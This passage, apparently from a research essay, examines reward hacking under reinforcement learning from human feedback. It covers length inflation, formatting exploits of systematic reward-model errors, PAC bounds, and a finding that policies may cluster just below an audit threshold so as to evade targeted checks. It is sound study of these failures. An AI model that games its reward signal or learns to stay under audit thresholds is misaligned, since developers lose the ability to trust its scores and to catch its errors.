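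But reinforcement learning can reach a strange response in small steps. It can reward slightly longer answers, sample from the new policy, and reward slightly longer ones again. In one of the settings that Wang, Du and colleagues tested, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens in this way. When the policy and the reward model both came from the Qwen family, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned gain in score by the end of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling from the original policy showed no such effect, so testing a reward model with best-of-n can miss errors that training will exploit.

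The policy's shared weights probably restrict it further. In the proof of the PAC lower bound, the labels of rare items are unrelated. If a reward model's errors were also unrelated, with a different overrated response for every prompt, a policy would have to discover each one separately. But a policy can exploit a systematic error, such as a bonus for confident detail, on thousands of prompts at once. All the exploits in these experiments rely on systematic errors. This is somewhat reassuring because developers can look for patterns, but it also means that an ordinary bias in the data is enough to create an error that a policy can exploit.

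Optimising a policy against the reward model takes the reward model away from the distribution it learned from, so a developer can no longer rely on a PAC guarantee or a held-out test. But losing the guarantee does not prove that the reward model will fail on the policy's new distribution, and neither does a PAC lower bound.

These differences could shrink as policies become more capable. Gao and colleagues did not study policies that deliberately manipulate the reward model, because theirs were too weak to do so, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can. Their policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than the one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for signs of evasion in the runs with targeted audits, where a response was not checked if two reward models disagreed about it by less than a fixed amount.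 Just below that threshold they found 3.7% more responses than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, and a policy can learn to stay below a threshold by trial and error, without any plan to deceive. A policy that could predict where its reward model and its developers disagree would have part of the knowledge that the adversary has in the theorems, though it still could not choose the target.
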